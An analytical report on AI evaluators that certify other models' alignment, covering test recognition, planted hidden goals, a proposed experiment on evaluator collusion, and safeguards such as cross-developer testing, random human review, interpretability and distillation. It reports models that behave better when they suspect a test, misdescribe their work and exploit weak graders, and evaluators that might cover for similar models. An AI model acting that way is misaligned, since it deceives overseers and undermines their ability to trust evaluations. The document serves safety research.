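The calculation also treats the cases as independent, which they rarely are. If 300 transcripts all come from one model with a planted goal, they mostly show whether the evaluator can detect that goal. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If those 14 were a random sample of the kinds of behaviour that might occur, an evaluator that found all of them could still, at 95% confidence, miss up to 19% of those kinds. Researchers chose the 14, so even that limit may not hold. By the same arithmetic,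 catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. That exercise is persuasive because of the quality of the evidence Bowman found, and the number of models adds little.

### When the evaluator recognises the test

The 80% figure is invented, but current models do recognise many tests. According to cheema, awareness of being tested affected a real choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and later 43% for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model.

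Anthropic tested these models as subjects, but a subject may soon become an evaluator, as Mythos 5 did within three months. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. An evaluator might therefore suspect that a case was planted without writing it down. If overseers treated only the planted cases with written suspicion as uninformative, they would overestimate how many of the others were informative.

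Recognising a test is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried to measure how much behaviour changes when a model is told it is being tested. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

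If an evaluator changed its behaviour as much as Fable 5.2 did, a test it recognised would reveal only about a fifth of its misconduct. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The chart covers one environment, and explicitly announcing a test is a much stronger cue than anything a careful tester would leave in.

The rest of peralice's findings suggest why a low score deserves some suspicion. Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate near zero in almost every environment of a benchmark that peralice's group was developing, and its average was about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the grader had wrongly marked the few runs flagged as cheating, because Fable 5.2's own account of its work seemed fine. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its solutions. It also cheated on an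 ordinary coding task that wasn't built as a trap. peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

To estimate how many planted cases are informative, overseers could give a mixture of planted and real cases to a different model of similar ability and ask it to sort them. If that model can tell them apart, the evaluator probably can too. This gives only a rough estimate, but it doesn't depend on the evaluator's honesty. Overseers shouldn't ask the evaluator itself, because one that wanted to look good could claim to have noticed nothing.

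Single transcripts are the easiest test cases to disguise, because overseers can slip one into a batch of real ones. A planted model is harder to disguise because it has to pass for the company's next model. An evaluator that has access to internal discussions, as Mythos 5 did, might notice that nobody at the company was talking about releasing it.

### How much assurance an assessment gives

Researchers at Redwood Research, which develops methods of AI control, have argued since 2024 that developers can make a stronger case that a misaligned model would fail to cause a catastrophe than that a model isn't misaligned. Developers can test safeguards by having a model attack them as hard as it can, but they mostly have to judge a model's motives from its behavior, and a misaligned model has reason to behave well while they watch. An assessment that finds no misalignment therefore gives weaker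 assurance than a developer needs to trust a model because of its values.

Planted goals partially answer this argument by letting a developer measure how often its assessment catches a model with a known fault, much as attacks test a safeguard. But the developer has to build the fault, and the results so far support only modest claims. Anthropic can say that its procedure, with a person reading transcripts, would probably catch a model that was openly sabotaging the company, but not one that hides its aims and knows when it is being tested.

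In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi raises a related worry about how developers carry their conclusions from one model to the next. Anthropic presents its argument for each new model as a set of changes to the previous argument. thezvi likes this format but worries that, because each change looks small, old arguments will stay in use after they have stopped being credible. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic conceded that the model's stronger covert abilities weakened some of the company's claims, but held that its conclusions had more support than they needed. thezvi tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

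Developers use other evidence besides audits. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and methods that read the model's internal activity. Reading internal activity is the best reply to Redwood's argument, because a model probably has less control over that activity than over what it writes. Monitoring and transcript reviews are weaker replies, since a careful model could behave well there too.

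In November, Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations, which warned that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends checking AI graders against human experts. This would catch a grader that is lenient with everyone, but it would miss one that is lenient only when it has something to protect, unless the experts' sample happened to include such a case.

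### Planting the goal in the evaluator

Researchers could test willingness to collude more directly by planting the hidden goal in the evaluator and checking whether it protects a subject with the same goal.

The hidden goal would have to concern other models' values, not just the evaluator's own scores. A reasonable starting point would be the behaviour of some *AuditBench* subjects, which care strongly about animal welfare and withhold information from users who might harm animals. Researchers could train an evaluator to want future AIs to share this priority, and train it not to disclose that goal. They should leave out any examples of the evaluator judging other models, because training on lenient verdicts would teach it to collude, and the experiment is meant to test whether collusion follows from the goal.

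The experiment would then vary three things. The evaluator either has the planted goal or is an ordinary copy of the same model. The subject either shares the goal or has a different one that is equally hard to find, such as a subtle bias towards promoting itself. A subject that fails faces either retraining or no consequence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the planted evaluator passes 20% of subjects of both kinds when nothing depends on the verdict. This establishes that it can find both goals. When failure leads to retraining, it passes 60% of the subjects that share its goal and still passes 20% of the others. The effect of the shared goal is

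(60 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 40 percentage points.

The ordinary copy should show an effect near zero. If it doesn't, something other than the planted goal is responsible.

If the planted evaluator instead became more lenient towards both kinds of subject when they faced retraining, it would seem to dislike causing harm in general. If it passed most of the subjects that shared its goal even when failing would have no consequences for them, it might simply see nothing wrong with caring so much about animals. In the experiment for separating bias from collusion, researchers have to infer the evaluator's motive from its verdicts, but here they would know at least one motive in advance.

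None of the studies discussed here gave an evaluator a hidden goal and then asked it to certify the values of a model that shared it. Rivera and colleagues trained monitors that covered for another model, but those monitors judged actions rather than values. Lynch and colleagues asked judges for verdicts on how a model had behaved and varied the verdicts' effect on future models, but they planted no goal in the judges. Anthropic's exercise with the four teams, *AuditBench*, and the sabotage audit planted goals only in the models being evaluated.

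A large effect would show that a hidden goal can produce collusion without any training in how to collude, but not that real evaluators have such goals. A small effect would be harder to interpret, because the training might have produced a habit of talking about animals instead of a goal that extends to other models, or the evaluator might have recognised the experiment. Researchers would also need to train several evaluators with several goals, because even a thousand verdicts from one evaluator would come from only one case of a planted goal.

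If some of the planted evaluators did collude, overseers could use them to test their defences. The overseers could mix these colluders with ordinary evaluators, give all the verdicts and transcripts to reviewers who don't know which is which, and count how many colluders the reviewers identify and how many honest evaluators they wrongly accuse.

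## Arrangements that make collusion harder

Overseers who can't verify an evaluator's values can still choose which model evaluates, limit what it knows, and gather evidence that doesn't pass through it. Each of these measures guards against honest bias, collusion, or both.

### An evaluator from another developer

An evaluator from a different company than the subject should favour the subject's model family less, share fewer of its blind spots and be less likely to have the same hidden goal. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a version of this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models.

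*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude model simulated users and situations, and Claude Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. No model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with bomb recipes, spyware and plans for attacks, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

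A Claude judge that rates a competitor's model at least as highly as Claude models shows no strong favouritism towards its own family. But the ranking depended on which model ran the audits. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, OpenAI's o3 no longer looked better than the Claude 4 models.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in return. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming. In a test for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. A rival's evaluator can therefore be unfairly harsh, and people need to check its work too.

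Unfamiliarity also made the tests less reliable. Anthropic used software built for Claude, in which GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required a model's private reasoning. It also published no scores for its scenarios about deception and self-preservation, which are the scores a certificate of values would need most, because the scenarios were so complicated that the investigator struggled to run them and the judge struggled to follow them.

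OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models when they were already on sale, too late to affect their release. OpenAI found that Anthropic's results largely matched problems it was already working on, though some scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were new. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their work because they take so much coordination. Relations between competitors can also deteriorate. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies said was unrelated to the tests.

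A successor agreement was close in 2026, according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* says the agreement would have been legally binding but would again have covered only commercially available models. SBS's Korean report *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* says it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the Hugging Face attack, and that both declined to comment. It adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that cooperation between leading developers could break antitrust law.

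Even a permanent exchange wouldn't stop an evaluator that dislikes harming any model, or that protects a value wherever it finds it.

### A weaker evaluator that is easier to trust

Overseers can also use a model that is too weak to collude well. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) calls a model trusted when people are confident that it isn't strategically hiding misalignment from audits, usually because it lacks the ability. But such a model also misses more problems.

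Let M be the weak model's miss rate, and assume that it never colludes. As before, let m be the strong model's miss rate when honest, and q the chance that it colludes if the subject is misaligned. The weak model passes fewer misaligned subjects when

M < q + (1 − q)m.

If M is 40% and m is 10%, the weak model is the better choice once q is above a third.

Using both evaluators is better still. At q = 1/3, the strong evaluator passes 40 of 100 misaligned subjects, 33 through collusion and 7 by mistake. The weak evaluator would catch about 20 of the 33, even if it caught none of the 7. With 900 sound subjects and a 5% false-alarm rate for each evaluator, adding the weak evaluator lowers the chance that a passed subject is misaligned from 4.5% to 2.4%, but produces about 43 more false alarms.

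Using an older, weaker model as the evaluator protects against collusion but not against bias, and a weak evaluator may be easier for the subject to fool. An older model isn't necessarily a trusted one, and if it comes from the subject's family, it may have passed its own habits on to the subject.

### Hiding the author and the consequences

Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer takes little effort, but it may not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to 200 medical questions, with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Without the names, the judges still favoured their own answers, by 1.24 on the study's measure of bias. Showing the names *reduced* this bias by 0.094, or about 8%. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or ways of reasoning.

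That would also explain why Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in their blind test, because selections of ready-made story elements have no writing style to recognise.

Developers could also try disguising the style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference. But when they removed the stylistic differences more completely, self-preference recovered. This may be because a judge comparing two answers that read alike chooses the one whose content it agrees with. Rewording can't remove that bias, and in an alignment assessment it might remove evidence.

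Developers can try to prevent collusion by hiding the consequences of a verdict from the evaluator. Mythos Preview mislabelled far fewer transcripts when Lynch and colleagues didn't tell it what the labels would be used for. However, a capable evaluator may know without being told that developers retrain models that fail.

Overseers could make the consequences truly uncertain by mixing the new model's sessions with others from retired models, released models and competitors' models. An evaluator that wanted to protect the new model would have to recognise its sessions or be lenient with all of them, and people could detect general leniency by checking whether the evaluator reported faults they had already confirmed in the older sessions. If nine in ten sessions came from other models, the AI evaluation would cost ten times as much. The method also can't work for a reviewer like Mythos 5,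 which needed to know which model the draft described.

### People reading a random sample

A random sample lets people see sessions that the evaluator would prefer them not to read. This helps against both bias and collusion, because the readers may not share the evaluator's blind spots or goals.

Having a person read the transcripts is slow. A typical transcript in Anthropic's 2025 exercise ran to about 6,000 words, which takes 24 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If a judge conceals misconduct in one transcript in a hundred, a person would have to read 300 transcripts for a 95% chance of catching it, which would take 120 hours. If the judge does so in one in a thousand, the person would have to read about 3,000, which is seven months of full-time work.

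Overseers can use those hours better by drawing most of the sample from sessions that the judge scored low for misconduct, since a colluding judge would give low scores to the misconduct it wanted to hide. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts, as Sam Bowman did to find the three saboteurs, works only if the judge scored all the transcripts honestly.

People can miss deliberate failures too, and they can't make up for it if an investigator asks easy questions. Employees of the developer may also want the release to go ahead.

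### Evidence from the subject's internals

The subject's internal activity can provide evidence that neither the subject nor the evaluator wrote. Prasanna and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity at one moment into words. They tested it on models from *AuditBench*, the collection of models with planted behaviours. They wrote the start of each model's answer, using words such as "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", then translated the model's activity just before it continued.

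The planted behaviour appeared in the translations 32–41% of the time for models with the milder secrecy training, but only 5–6% of the time for models with the tougher kind, which penalised confessions. Without the leading words, it rarely appeared. A clean result may mean that the investigators didn't prompt the right thought, or that the model doesn't represent its behaviour in a form the tool can translate.

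This evidence can counter both bias and collusion if people or a trusted model interpret it. But collecting it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. In the 2025 exercise, each company could only send messages to the other's models and read the replies.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work with internal resources that can include training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish what it finds.

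### Keeping the evidence for later evaluators

Stored transcripts let a better evaluator check an earlier verdict, but they can't make up for an investigator that went easy on the subject. To repeat the audit, overseers also need an exact copy of the subject and the same scenarios, tools and instructions. Without that copy, they may test a different model, as may have happened when the peer-preservation researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash.

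Storing records of the evaluation may also deter collusion. An evaluator can estimate what today's readers will notice, but it is less able to predict what a much more capable successor might find in the same records. This works only if the evaluator cares about being discovered later and the successor doesn't share its hidden goal.

Keeping a possibly dangerous model requires secure storage and creates a risk of theft. Overseers also learn of a mistake only after they have relied on the certificate. Cross-developer testing can make storage harder. Mint reports that under the proposed deal neither company would keep the other's data, so the company whose model was being tested would have to preserve the evidence.

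Bowman and colleagues suggest publishing evaluation materials so outsiders can run the tests themselves, which takes less coordination than a joint exercise. But a later model may learn to recognise published scenarios if they end up in its training data.

### Auditing a student of the suspect model

Redwood Research has proposed auditing a weaker imitation of a suspect model. Overseers would have the suspect model answer ordinary questions, train a less capable model to imitate those answers (a process called distillation), and then audit the less capable model.

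If the student inherits the teacher's misalignment, it may lack the skill to hide it. If the student doesn't inherit it, the overseers have a harmless model with some of the teacher's abilities, which they could use as a trusted evaluator. Redwood calls this a "double bind" for the teacher.

Earlier research found that a student model can pick up a teacher model's traits from data that has nothing to do with them, an effect called subliminal learning. A student could therefore learn a hidden goal even from answers about restaurants or films. The trait presumably changes the teacher's choice of words slightly, and a student that copies thousands of those choices shifts towards the same trait. But hiding a goal from auditors depends on abilities such as recognising a test, and ordinary questions give the student little practice at that.

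Prasanna and colleagues tested part of this idea on 14 *AuditBench* models with the milder secrecy training. They had each model (the teacher) answer everyday requests, and trained an ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B (the student) on the words the teacher ranked as most likely at each point. They then asked the teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants.

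| Instructions to the model | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| A name only | 4% | 16% |
| Be transparent about your secret goal | 7% | 40% |
| State your goal plainly in every answer | 22% | 65% |

The figures are average shares of answers. The students' figures come from the best of 35 points during training, but giving the teachers the same advantage would raise their figure only from 22% to about 26%.

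Pressing a model to confess a secret goal can make it invent one, so the researchers also trained a student on a teacher with no planted behaviour. This student's invented confessions matched 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time, but matched the other two, seeking emotional attachment and promoting itself, 16.5% of the time.

The best evidence for subliminal learning came from the model that became peppier as conversations went on. Its student trained only on single replies, which can't show a change over a conversation, yet it described the habit in over 80% of answers under the most direct instructions. Removing every reply that openly displayed a planted behaviour from the training data also did not significantly change confession rates.

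Some students confessed more early in training than later. The researchers think these students learned the behaviour faster than they learned to hide it. Overseers should therefore audit the student throughout training instead of only at the end.

One of the method's two important failures involved a much smaller student, Llama 3.1 8B, which confessed in only 18% of answers under the most direct instructions, slightly less often than the teachers. Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student started from the same base model. The researchers now suggest using an earlier version of the suspect model, from before its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This weakens the proposal, because an early version of a very capable model might already be able to hide its goals.

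Students of teachers with the tougher secrecy training confessed in only 7% of answers. These teachers may have learned to hide their behaviours more thoroughly, or may have become much less aware of them. The researchers favour the second explanation, partly because the translations of internal activity rarely named the behaviours. The successes came from the kind of model that *AuditBench*'s investigator was already best at catching.

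The central claim is still untested. The *AuditBench* models keep secrets because they were trained to deny having them, not because they can outwit an auditor. A more capable teacher might control its outputs well enough to withhold the subliminal signal. Redwood also doesn't expect the method to reveal a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger, and when the researchers planted a trigger of this kind, it did not transfer.

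A confession from a student would be strong evidence only if sound teachers rarely produce misaligned students. A reader asked on Redwood Research's blog whether a sound teacher might produce a misaligned student, and the reply was that this seemed "pretty unlikely", but sceptics may want more than that. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* similarly warned about an earlier proposal to question a student during training about sabotage in the data. It said a detection was unlikely to persuade sceptics by itself, because the supporting evidence would be complex and hard to verify.

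There is also some evidence that distillation can pass on a teacher's skills without passing on much of its other traits. In a separate experiment, distillation raised a student's score on olympiad mathematics problems from 40% to about 77%. When the student trained repeatedly on 1,000 examples instead of once on 16,000, it named the teacher's favourite animal 2% of the time instead of 34%, without doing worse at mathematics. But a favourite animal is a very mild stand-in for misalignment. If an evaluator had inherited a hidden goal, overseers would be relying on it because they believed it had none.

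Distillation takes little compute compared with the original training, and overseers could apply it to a suspect evaluator as well as to the model it evaluates. It mainly defends against concealment. A biased auditor could still misread the student (the distilled model), though if the student confesses plainly, people can read the confession for themselves.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

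Changing the terms on which human auditors work can make them more honest. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this over two years in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit annual audits and chose and paid their own auditors. Some audits cost less than measuring the pollution would have, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

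The rules already limited auditors to three consecutive years with a plant, and auditors who cheated could be disqualified. Even so, independent measurements at ordinary plants indicated that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and assigned half of them to a new system with four features:

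- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks.

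Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, a drop of 23 percentage points. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these auditors' reports across the two systems, the improvement held, so the new system did not succeed just by attracting more honest people. Because the experiment introduced the features together, it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

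Overseers of AI can copy random assignment by drawing an evaluator by lot from several developers' models, so that a subject or its developer can't pick a lenient one. The lottery is much less useful if every model in the pool has the same goal. People can also do backchecks by rereading randomly chosen transcripts or having another investigator repeat randomly chosen sessions. Training an evaluator on cases with known answers is the closest match to paying for accuracy, but the auditors in Gujarat already wanted the money, whereas an AI evaluator may not already want the reward it gets in training.

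Central payment has no direct counterpart for an AI evaluator, which doesn't depend on the subject for income, but it matters for the human organisations that oversee AI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside organisation working inside the company, and will pay for the work directly. This arrangement is close to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic and Accenture also already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

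Developers may also influence what evaluators publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

The biggest difference between auditing a plant's emissions and auditing an AI's values is in what the auditors measure. A second technician can take another sample from the same chimney, and the plant can't make the smoke look cleaner because it suspects a test. No instrument measures values that way. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research on how hard it is to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of a test. Backchecks can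 therefore verify an evaluator's account of a session much better than they can verify its final certificate.

### Combining the safeguards

| Safeguard | Against bias | Against collusion | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer's evaluator | Partly | Partly | Access and coordination | It protects any model, or shares the blind spot |
| Weaker trusted evaluator | No | Yes | More misses | The subject fools it |
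| Hidden author | Slightly | Slightly | Almost none | The evaluator recognises the style |
| Hidden consequences | No | Partly | Extra sessions as cover | The evaluator guesses them |
| Human reading at random | Yes | Yes | Time | Faults are rare, or the questions were easy |
| Evidence from internals | Yes | Yes | Access to weights | The tool can't find the goal |
| Stored evidence | Later | Later | Secure storage | The next evaluator has the same fault |
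| Distilled student | Slightly | Partly | A training run | The goal doesn't transfer, or the skill of hiding it does |

Safeguards that look very different can share a weakness. If the subject recognises every test and behaves well, an evaluator from another developer, a blinded evaluator and a person reading at random will all see good behaviour. Reading the subject's internals or distilling a student model from it could still work, because neither requires the subject to misbehave during the audit. But both methods largely failed on the *AuditBench* models with the tougher secrecy training, and both may have failed for the same reason.

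Combining two methods helps less when they tend to fail on the same models. Suppose half of misaligned models represent their goals clearly and half don't, and each method catches 90% of the first half and 10% of the second. Each method then misses 50% of misaligned models overall. Together they would miss 1% of the first half and 81% of the second, or 41% overall, compared with 25% if their failures were unrelated. Adding a cruder check that also missed half of misaligned models, but for reasons unrelated to the other two, would cut the 41% to about 20%.
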